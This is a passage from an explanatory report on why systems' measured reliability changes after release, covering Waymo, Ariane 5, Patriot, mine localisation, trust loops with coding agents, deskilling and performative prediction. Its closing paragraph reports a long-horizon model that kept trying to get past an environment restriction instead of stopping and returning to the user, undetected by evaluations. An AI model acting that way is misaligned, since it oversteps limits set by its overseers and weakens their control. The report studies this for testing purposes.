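Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That fits Waymo's account, and it shows how much a test's coverage depends on what the tester counts as part of the system. A test of the car alone leaves out the remote staff it relies on and the other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a technology research centre at Stanford Law School, points out that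 some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent.

The scale of the harm is less certain. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, and in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. The city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In one, a stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling more than two and a half hours, most of it on hold. The city accepts that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars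 from those of the power cut using its records, and believes that staff left many incidents unreported because they were busy with the emergency.

At a later city hearing, Waymo apologized and said the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

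### A new person carrying a new phone

Developers have long known that a system's measured reliability can change with new users. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system whose measured reliability in beta testing, a trial by users before general release, differed from what its developers had expected. It attributes the difference to the operational profile. Few studies deliberately vary the user and measure the effect. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues did so in two German mines for *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026).

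Satellite navigation does not work underground, so researchers trained neural networks to recognise locations from the way ore and rock distort the Earth's magnetic field, which differs from place to place. They measured the field with the magnetic sensors in ordinary smartphones. At the first site, a historic silver mine, two people made eleven recording walks with three phones. The networks had to identify 95 classes, most of which combined a numbered marker with a direction of travel.

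Developers usually test such a system with a random split. They cut the recordings into short windows, train on a random selection of them, and test on the rest. The windows in this study overlapped. The longest contained 700 readings, or 14 seconds of walking, and could start just one reading apart. Neighbouring windows then shared 99.86% of their readings, so most test windows had a near copy in the training data.

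Platte and colleagues compared this method with two harder tests, one on a phone that had supplied no training data and one on a person and a phone that were both absent from training. They scored the networks by macro-averaged precision. Precision for one location is the share of the network's reports of that location that are correct, and the macro average gives every location equal weight. Guessing at random would score about 0.01. The researchers trained 112 network configurations for all three tests, with these results:

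| New in the test | Median score | Median overstatement by the random split |
|---|---|---|
| Neither phone nor person | 0.992 | |
| Phone | 0.797 | 0.14 |
| Person and phone | 0.532 | 0.41 |

The last column is the median of the per-configuration differences, so it does not equal the difference between the median scores.

The difference of 0.41 is large, but it has two causes that the study cannot fully separate. The person and phone changed, and the near copies made the random split too easy, even as a test for the original users. Testing on a new walk by the same person with the same phone would have helped to separate these causes. The study also had only two people in each mine, so it shows that a new person can make a large difference, but not how large the difference usually is.

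The random split was also a poor guide for choosing a network. Configurations that used only the total strength of the field learned almost nothing. Among the rest, a configuration's score on the random split had no clear relation to its score on the harder tests. At the second site, a former uranium mine, adding data about the phone's tilt and heading typically raised the random-split score by 0.01 but lowered the score with a new person by 0.17, so a developer who relied on the random split would have made the system worse for new users.

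Thirty-four months after the first recordings, the researchers returned to the silver mine with one of the original walkers and a phone that had not been on sale during the first campaign. They tested the old networks without retraining them. Among the networks that had never been trained on this walker's data, the median score with the most successful type of input fell from 0.656 to 0.187. Half of that fall occurred because only 42 of the 95 classes were still accessible, and the score counted every inaccessible class as zero. Over the 42 accessible classes, the median was 0.422.

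The remaining fall of about 0.23 is an upper limit on the effect of changes in the magnetic field, because the new phone may also have contributed to it and some changes in the correct answers did. The mine's markers had disappeared since the first campaign, so the researchers had to reconstruct their positions from plans and landmarks. A network could therefore give the old location correctly and still be marked wrong.

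### Which of these changes were foreseeable

Ariane 5's trajectory was the easiest change to foresee, since the engineers had calculated it before the flight. The Inquiry Board also describes how engineers could have tested the unit on the ground, by feeding it simulated acceleration signals for the predicted flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The Board concluded that this test would have exposed the fault, and simulations after the accident reproduced the whole failure.

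The Army had less warning about Patriot, but enough to work out when it would fail. American commanders did not attach data recorders to their batteries, because they feared that the recorders might cause a shutdown. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Patriot loses its target when the shift reaches 50%. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, simple arithmetic gives a limit of 20 hours. Army officials did not do that calculation, because they assumed that Israeli use was atypical.

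Army officials corrected the software, and on 21 February they warned Patriot users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would have taken 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Waymo called the combination of circumstances in the power cut a novel challenge. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, replied that widespread power cuts and earthquakes will certainly happen, and that emergency plans should grow with the size of the fleet. The city has the stronger case, because Waymo knew from smaller outages that its cars requested help at dark signals, and it knew how many cars it had added since, even though nobody could have predicted the date. Problems with the hotline had also appeared earlier, during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes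 in total, without an effective response.

The other changes were harder to anticipate in detail. Microsoft could see that its chat had no fixed length, but it learned what people would do in a two-hour chat only by letting them try. Platte and colleagues could not have tested a phone that did not yet exist, and setting aside one of their existing phones as a substitute gave too optimistic a forecast. One configuration had a median score of 0.953 on a phone it had not trained on, but 0.407 on the new phone 34 months later, even counting only the accessible locations.

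Before release, a developer can record the highest values reached in testing for running time, horizontal velocity, conversation length and the number of simultaneous requests. The Ariane Board similarly recommended that suppliers declare the operating limits of critical equipment, and that reviewers identify every assumption in the software about the values it would receive and check each one against the intended use.

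A list is useful only if someone compares it with the new conditions. Ariane's engineers had identified seven variables that could cause the kind of error that led to the rocket's loss. They protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They left the others unprotected, including the one that later failed, because they believed these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data.

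## How people adapt to a system and change what it is asked to do

People also change what they ask of a system because of how well it has worked for them. Someone who has received fifty good answers will probably hand over a harder task next and check the result less carefully. The failure rate can then rise even though the same people are using the same system in the same surroundings.

### The trust and delegation loop

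Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones. A new user gives it one hard task in ten, so the overall failure rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

After some months of good results, the user gives it four hard tasks in ten:

0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.06%

The failure rate is now 3.5 times as high. A tester could have calculated this in advance only by measuring the failure rates on easy and hard tasks separately.

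The user's checking changes too. Suppose the new user catches 80% of the failures, and the same user later catches only 20%:

| | At first | Some months later |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 10% | 40% |
| Tasks that fail | 0.59% | 2.06% |
| Tasks with a failure the user catches | 0.47% | 0.41% |
| Tasks with a failure the user misses | 0.12% | 1.65% |

The user now misses 14 times as many failures as before but notices slightly fewer. The system therefore seems to the user to have improved, which is a reason to trust it with even more.

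These numbers are invented, and the loop works this way only if harder tasks fail more often and if users delegate more and check less. The first condition usually holds. In the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a human longer. The evidence on user behavior is more mixed. Users may also learn which tasks to keep for themselves and how to phrase the ones they hand over, both of which lower the failure rate.

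### How users supervise a coding agent

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, among accounts opened after 19 September 2025, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

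Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users stopped it in about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent, letting it run and stepping in when something goes wrong. In its view, beginners have little need to interrupt because they approve each step beforehand.

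That is a plausible reading, but the interruptions don't show how many errors users catch. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only about a third of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user watching the agent will notice if it hangs but may miss a subtle mistake in the code.

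The comparison also has a selection problem. To reach 750 sessions within the five months before publication, a user had to average about five sessions a day. People who use the agent that heavily may have differed from casual users from the beginning, so the rise from 20% to 40% may not show how any one person changed. Anthropic points out that some of the rise may also come from users adjusting the default settings to their taste rather than from growing trust.

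The longest turns also grew longer. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so a tester who sampled typical turns would have missed the change. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Anthropic suggests growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements as causes.

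The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have swapped hobby projects for more narrowly defined work. Turn length reflects all these influences, and Anthropic says it can't separate them.

The study also looked at customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. A human was involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People thus supervise a smaller share of actions on the tasks where failure is more likely. This may be because approving every step becomes tedious when a task has hundreds of them. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

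### What long-term users do differently

By contrast, the March 2026 edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) found that people who had opened their accounts at least six months earlier brought harder work than everyone else. The data covered one week of use in February. For each additional year since sign-up, the schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rose by almost a year. People who had joined a year earlier used 38% of their conversations for personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users.

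But the long-term users were much less likely to give Claude an instruction and leave the rest to it, and more likely to work through a task with it in several rounds. Anthropic had suggested a year earlier that experienced users might automate more, and says these results count against that idea.

Their conversations also succeeded more often, by about 5 percentage points. Part of this difference came from the choice of tasks, since it shrank to about 3 points when the researchers compared users within the same narrowly defined task. When they also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country, it was about 4 points. If experience causes this improvement, the failure rates fᵢ depend partly on the user's skill and can fall as users gain experience, even while their mix of tasks gets harder.

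The data can't establish that experience with the system improves people's results. Many early adopters may have been programmers who would have written good prompts on their first day. People who got poor results may have left, and the sample contains only those who stayed. Controlling for the task removes neither problem. Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so an error that looks convincing to the model would count as a success.

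The two Anthropic studies are compatible because they cover different products and measure different things. A programmer can let an agent run without approving each action and still revise the work several times. Together, the studies give good evidence that experienced users attempt harder work, and some evidence that those users approve fewer individual steps. Neither study measures the rate of undetected errors, which should rise if the loop is operating.

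Averages over all users can hide these changes. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the schooling needed to understand the average prompt on Claude's consumer site fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years as more casual users joined. A developer who tracked only that average would conclude that requests were getting easier, even if every existing user was making harder ones.

### Doctors who had worked with AI

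Delegating work to a system may also affect how well people do it themselves. This matters for safety because the person using the system often has to catch its mistakes and take over when it is unavailable.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using an AI system to mark suspicious growths in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days but not others. The researchers compared the detection rate in examinations done without AI during roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

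The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

The study was observational, and the mix of patients changed at the same time. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which would tend to lower the detection rate because adenomas are much more common in older people. The share of men rose, which would tend to raise it because men have more adenomas. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. However, this adjustment can't correct for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

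Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have worked faster, but the researchers could not check this because they had no data on how long each examination took. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

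Before the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of colonoscopies without AI and 25.3% of those with it. If the fall in the rate without AI is real, the difference of about 3 points between the two later rates overstates the AI's benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit in the same way, because the doctors in the comparison group were also using AI on other patients.

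A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they used AI, while they used it, and after its removal. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
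|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using the AI was statistically significant. Neither group was significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. The inexperienced doctors' results are hard to interpret because these doctors were learning anyway. On average, their last phase came 17 months after their first, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in that last phase.

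Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies addressed different questions, since the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Doctors might become less attentive while alternating and recover after giving up AI, which would explain both results, but nobody has tested this directly. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in detection without AI, though it ran for three years, long enough for the doctors' skills to change for other reasons. Together, the colonoscopy studies provide little evidence of a lasting loss of skill, but a temporary loss remains possible.

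A field experiment in schools supports the general concern more strongly. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) reports that Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand pupils, some of whom had help from GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those pupils did better during practice, but when the help ended they did worse than pupils who had never had it. A version of the system with tutoring safeguards largely avoided the harm, so the effect depends on the product's design as well as on the presence of AI.

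### When the data depend on the model

Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction in 2020 as a framework for cases in which deploying a model changes the distribution of the data it later receives. Machine learning developers ordinarily assume that the data come from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction, the distribution is D(θ), where θ stands for the deployed model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

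Developers often respond to changed data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect new data, fit the next model to those data, and repeat. Whether this process settles depends on three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models differ by one unit in their parameters, their data distributions differ by at most ε. The distance between distributions here is the average distance by which one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other.
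- β limits how strongly a change in the data affects training. Training follows the slope of a loss function, which measures how bad the model's errors are, and β is the most that this slope can change when a data point changes by one unit.
- γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. A large γ means that the data determine the best model firmly, so a small disturbance does not move it far.

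Suppose two models differ by a distance d. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes that training follows differ by at most βεd. When the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, a difference of that size in the slope moves the best parameters by at most βεd/γ. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, which is the same as

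ε < γ/β

each round brings the models closer together, and repeated retraining settles on one model from any starting point.

Suppose, for example, that 2% of a bank's borrowers would default if the bank treated them as free of risk. The bank charges higher interest when its model predicts more defaults, and each percentage point in the prediction causes another 0.8% of borrowers to default. The bank's first model, trained on old data, predicts 2%, but the actual rate is 2% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. The bank retrains and predicts 3.6%, and 4.9% default. With further retraining, the rate rises to 5.9%, then 6.7%, and approaches 10%, where the prediction and the outcome agree. Here ε is 0.8, and if the bank trains its model by minimising squared error, γ/β is 1, so the condition holds. If each percentage point in the prediction caused another 1.2% of borrowers to default, ε would exceed the limit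 and the rate would keep climbing until something else stopped it.

The model that predicts 10% is called a stable point because retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. Stability guarantees only that no other model would fit those data better. In the example, most of the defaults at the stable point happen because the bank predicted them. The stable model also doesn't have the smallest error once its effect on borrowers is counted. Its average squared error is 0.09, while a model that always predicted zero would lead to a default rate of 2% and an average squared error of 0.02. Researchers call a model performatively optimal if it minimises this error on the data it causes. Finding one is harder than finding a stable point. According to *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022), all methods existing at the time needed strong assumptions about how the data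 respond to the model.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately, regardless of how its predictions influence the data, but that these accurate predictions are often undesirable. Accuracy after release is therefore weak evidence that a system is doing any good.

The condition ε < γ/β is also hard to apply to a language model. Large neural networks generally have no positive γ, because many settings of their parameters fit the data about equally well, and nobody has measured ε for the people who use such a model. The condition is sufficient for retraining to settle, but retraining may also settle when the condition doesn't hold. For a tester, the theory is mainly useful as a warning that data from before release come from the distribution under the old model, so the failure rate on them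 can differ from the rate under D(θ) even if the tests were realistic at the time.

### Populations that remember earlier models

The notation D(θ) implies that the data depend only on the model now in use. People's reactions usually take time, and what they do today may depend on systems they used last year. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the response depend on the current state of the population as well as on the model. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) writes their rule as

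D(t+1) = T(D(t), h)

where h is the model, D(t) is the distribution at time t, and T describes how the population changes from one period to the next.

Brown and colleagues identify conditions under which two retraining methods still reach an equilibrium under such a rule, and show that the equilibrium is close to an optimal model. Their framework also covers groups that respond at different speeds because some have less information or money. Early data then come mainly from the groups that respond fastest, so a developer could mistake their reaction for everyone's.

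A short trial can understate a model's effect when people respond to it gradually. Suppose a quarter of the remaining change in the bank's default rate happens each month. With the prediction held at 2%, defaults would eventually rise from 2% to 3.6%, but the rate would be 2.4% after one month and 3.1% after four. A bank that ended its trial after a month would see only a quarter of the model's effect. Withdrawing the model would not restore the old rate immediately, because borrowers who had already fallen behind would need time to recover.

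This is why researchers define success over the long run in such cases. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the goal as finding a single model that has a low long-term loss if the developer deploys it and leaves it in place. Brown and colleagues assumed that the influence of older models on the data fades geometrically, whereas *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the data depend on the whole history of deployed models in any way. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) gives cases in which retraining settles faster when it uses data collected under earlier models.

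*Evolutionary Prediction Games* studies a process close to the trust loop. The population is a mixture of groups, each with its own fixed distribution, and the groups' shares change depending on how accurate the model is for each. In the weighted sum for q, the shares pᵢ now depend on the failure rates fᵢ. The overall failure rate falls if people use a system more for tasks where it works well and give up on the others, but it rises if success on easy tasks leads them to try hard ones. The theory allows both effects, so only data on real users can show which is stronger.

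### A medical alarm that changes its own records

Hospitals use predictive models to warn staff about patients who may soon deteriorate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that medical predictions, unlike weather forecasts, are meant to prevent the events they predict. If staff act on a warning successfully, the records show a patient who was flagged as high-risk and stayed well. Someone who later uses those records to evaluate the model will count that warning as a false alarm.

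Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. The alarm flags 160 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff treat all 160, which prevents three-quarters of the 80 deteriorations.

| | Without treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 160 (50%) | 20 of 160 (12.5%) |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 840 (2.4%) | 20 of 840 (2.4%) |
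| Share of deteriorations the alarm flagged | 80% | 50% |
| All deteriorations | 100 | 40 |

The alarm prevented 60 deteriorations, but it seems to have become much less accurate when measured on the new records. It appears less accurate the better the treatment works, so a hospital that monitored only the alarm's accuracy might switch it off. According to *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, accuracy can be a paradoxical notion in this kind of situation.

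Retraining on these records can harm patients. The flagged patients might share a pattern of blood pressure and heart rate that carries a 50% risk without treatment. In the new records, patients with this pattern deteriorate only 12.5% of the time because they received extra treatment. If the hospital treats patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, a model trained on the new records will no longer flag these patients. Staff will stop the extra treatment, and 80 of them will deteriorate instead of 20. The next set of records will show a 50% risk again, and a model trained on those records will go back to flagging these patients.

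Retraining never settles in this example because the staff's response is abrupt. When the predicted risk falls from just above 20% to just below it, the actual risk rises from 12.5% to 50%, so no finite ε can describe how the data change in response. No single prediction for these patients can be right. The hospital could make the predictions correct on average by giving 80% of the patients a predicted risk just above 20% and the other 20% a predicted risk just below it, since 0.8 × 12.5% + 0.2 × 50% = 20%. But it would then be withholding treatment from a fifth of its high-risk patients.

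The records are more useful if they include the treatment. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats a prediction as an intervention with its own causal effect on the outcome. An analyst who takes this view would try to estimate each patient's risk without treatment, and would need to know who received a warning and what staff did about it. That risk is difficult to estimate if staff treat every flagged patient, because the records then contain no similar untreated patients.

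A randomised trial avoids the problem by comparing the number of deteriorations on wards that use the alarm with the number on wards that do not. In the example, these would be 40 per 1,000 patients with the alarm and 100 without it. Such a trial can show that using the alarm helps. Mukundan and colleagues stress that the evidence applies to the combination of model, staff and working methods tested, so the result may no longer hold if the hospital later has fewer nurses to answer the warnings.

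### Whether users stop when errors become noticeable

The trust loop might limit itself, because users would hand over harder tasks only until they noticed too many errors. Suppose the user in the first example checks everything and accepts one failure in a hundred tasks. With failure rates of 0.1% on easy tasks and 5% on hard ones, the user reaches that limit when 18% of the tasks are hard. If a new model halves the failure rate on hard tasks, the user can raise the share of hard tasks to 38% before reaching the same limit. The new model would do clearly better in tests, but the failure rate in use would still be 1% because the user had given it more hard tasks.

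The evidence that users generally keep pushing a system until their results get worse is weak. If they did, we would not expect long-term users to be more successful than new ones, as they are in the Economic Index. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that people give its models less autonomy than the models can handle. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, that Claude Opus 4.5 had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human nearly five hours. By contrast, Anthropic found that only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. These figures are not directly comparable, because METR measures how long a person would need and Anthropic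 measures how long the agent runs. A 50% success rate would also be far too low for most work.

The idea also holds only if users can see the failures. This is easiest in programming, where code often fails visibly when run. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it, so users may keep delegating long after a programmer would have noticed a problem.

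Rare failures give users almost no information about the failure rate. Someone who gives 5,000 tasks a year to a system that fails seriously once in 10,000 tasks has about a 61% chance of having no serious failure that year. If harder tasks triple the failure rate, the chance is still 22%, and most other users would see only one or two failures, too few to tell that the rate had changed.

Under the 3/N rule, a user who has completed 750 sessions without a serious failure can claim, at 95% confidence, only that such failures occur in fewer than one session in 250. If 75 of those sessions involved hard tasks, the limit for hard tasks is one in 25. By 750 sessions, many of Anthropic's users approve every action automatically. That may be sensible for code changes they can easily undo, but their good experience so far is weak evidence about the risk of, for example, a deleted database.

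Some failures go unnoticed even when they are common. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma sees an apparently healthy bowel, and any cancer may appear only years later. In the Polish study, each doctor performed about 34 examinations without AI in the three months after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, so the average doctor found adenomas in about two fewer examinations, a change too small for any of them to distinguish from chance in their own work. The researchers could see the decline only by pooling the records of all 19 doctors.

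## How an agent's abilities and actions change the situations it meets

Users choose most of a chatbot's inputs, but an agent working by itself influences many of its own, because each action helps determine what it sees next. A coding agent that opens a log file must interpret the log, while one that reruns the program must interpret a new error message. After twenty such steps, two agents that started from the same request may be working on different problems. A change in how an agent acts can therefore change its inputs even if the users, their requests and the surroundings stay the same.

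The theory of this effect comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. An agent's state is its situation at a given step, and its policy is how it chooses actions.

### How far a small change in behaviour can move an agent

The state distribution describes how often an agent finds itself in each state when it follows a given policy. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a version that gives later steps less weight:

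d(s) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …]

P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s after t steps. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the γ in the condition for retraining. If a run continues after each step with probability γ, d(s) is the probability that it ends in state s. When γ is 0.99, the run lasts 100 steps on average.

Suppose a developer modifies the agent. In any one state, the difference between the old and new policies is the total variation distance between their action probabilities. If the old agent always asks before deleting a file and the new one asks 97% of the time, the difference in that state is 3%. Let δ be the average of these differences over the states that the old agent visits. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new state distribution d′ satisfies

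‖d′ − d‖₁ ≤ 2γδ/(1 − γ)

The left side is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all states. It is twice the total variation distance, so its maximum is 2, which it reaches when the two distributions have no state in common.

The bound holds because the new actions send at most a share δ of the probability to different states at any one step. That share counts twice, once for the states that lose it and once for the states that gain it. The change can then affect every later step, and the weights of those steps relative to the current one, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ).

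When γ is 0.99, the bound is 198δ. An average difference δ of 1% gives a bound of 1.98 out of a maximum of 2, which guarantees only that the old and new state distributions overlap by at least 1%.

An agent can reach this limit. For example, two versions of a research agent might differ only in their first action, with one opening the company archive and the other searching the web, and never see the same material afterwards. The first step carries 1% of the weight, so the average difference in action is 1%, but the other 99% of the weight falls on entirely different states. If the versions instead differed by 1% in every state, the distance would be at most 0.995, about half the maximum. A tester cannot determine which case applies from the average difference alone.

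Achiam and colleagues wanted to use the bound to train robots without letting them break safety limits. They found that rules based strictly on it might allow only very small changes per update when γ is close to 1, and they used a looser rule in practice. They set γ to 0.995 in their experiments. At that value, a 1% difference would give a bound of 3.98, nearly twice the largest possible distance.

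An identity that Achiam and colleagues credit to Kakade and Langford (2002) shows why state distributions matter for testing. It expresses the difference in performance between two policies as an average over the states that the new policy visits. A tester who has observed only the old policy has no sample of those states.

Even a small chance of acting differently at each step makes two agents likely to diverge over a long task. Suppose they start in the same state, meet the same chance events, and have a 1% chance of acting differently at each step. The probability that they take the same actions for 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so they diverge in about 63% of runs. Over 10 steps they diverge in about 10% of runs, and over 500 steps in more than 99%. Agents that diverge can still do equally well. For example, two coding agents may read the same files in a different order and write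 equally good programs.

### Errors that compound

In imitation learning, a developer records an expert, such as a driver, and trains a program to choose the action the expert chose in each recorded situation. The developer then tests the program on further recordings and finds that it picks a wrong action with probability ε. This error rate applies to the situations the expert got into. When the program drives by itself, one mistake can take it to the edge of the road, where the expert never went and the program has no examples to follow.

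*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a result by Ross and Bagnell about such programs. If each of T steps can carry a penalty of at most 1, the program's expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. Doubling the length of the task can therefore quadruple the extra penalty.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal argument for the square. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the program is lost from then on, it gets the remaining T − t + 1 steps wrong, counting the mistake itself. Adding up over all possible values of t gives about εT²/2 wrong steps, as long as εT is small. With an error probability of one in a thousand, the expected numbers are:

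| Steps in the task | Wrong steps if each mistake affects one step | Wrong steps if the program never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

A test on the expert's recordings would give an error rate of 0.1% in every row. Without recovery, lengthening the task from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the expected number of wrong steps by 89. The growth slows after that, because a program cannot get more steps wrong than the task has.

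Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer lets the program act, records the states it gets into, asks the expert what to do in each, adds the answers to the training data and retrains the program. After several rounds, the data cover the program's own mistakes. The method outperformed earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

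Their analysis also shows when errors stop compounding. Let ε now be the error rate in the states the program itself reaches, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. The extra cost is then at most uTε. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task, T. But u can be as large as T if one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, and the extra cost can then grow with the square of T. This is why *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* can prove that no algorithm avoids quadratic growth without additional assumptions.

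A tester can apply the same idea by having the agent carry out whole tasks instead of grading its next action in recorded situations. The agent's own actions then affect which situations it meets during the test and how often. The measured failure rate includes compounding errors, but it holds only for the tested version of the agent and tasks of the same length, and only if the test environment responds as the real one will.

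### Agents that recover

An agent that can recover from its mistakes may spend much less time off course than one that can't, even if both make mistakes equally often. Suppose an agent makes a wrong move in 1% of its steps and takes three steps on average to recover. It spends about 3% of its time off course, however long the task lasts. An agent with the same error rate that never recovers has a 63% chance of being off course by the hundredth step.

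*ACPO* (2023) analyses agents that run indefinitely in an environment where they can eventually reach any state from any other. Its bound on the difference between two long-run state distributions depends on the expected number of steps to reach a state. The worst case for discounted runs need not apply in these environments.

Real tasks often allow mistakes that an agent can't undo. A driver who drifts can steer back into the lane, but an agent that deletes a database with no backup can't restore it. Even when a mistake can be undone, the agent has to notice it first. A crash gives a coding agent an obvious reason to go back, but a research agent that misreads a source may build ten more steps on the misreading without seeing any sign of trouble.

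The discounted bound also treats every difference in action as leading to a new situation, but many don't, since two phrasings of a search often return the same page. The bound is therefore too pessimistic for most agents, but a tester can't tell by how much without observing which situations the modified agent meets.

### Greater skill and longer runs

A more capable agent gets further into its tasks. Suppose a task has five stages and only the last involves a company's live customer records. An agent that completes each stage half the time reaches the last stage in 6% of its runs, while one that completes each stage 90% of the time reaches it in 66%.

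If the weaker agent never damaged the records in 1,000 test runs, the 3/N rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its probability of damage per run. But only about 62 of those runs reached the last stage, because the weaker agent usually failed before it got to the records. The stronger agent reaches that stage ten times as often, so even if it behaved exactly like the weaker one there, the upper bound for it from the same tests would be 3.1%.

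OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case of this. When the company's earlier models met a restriction in their working environment, they stopped and returned to the user. The model built for very long autonomous work often kept trying, and the company's evaluations had not caught its unwanted behaviour.

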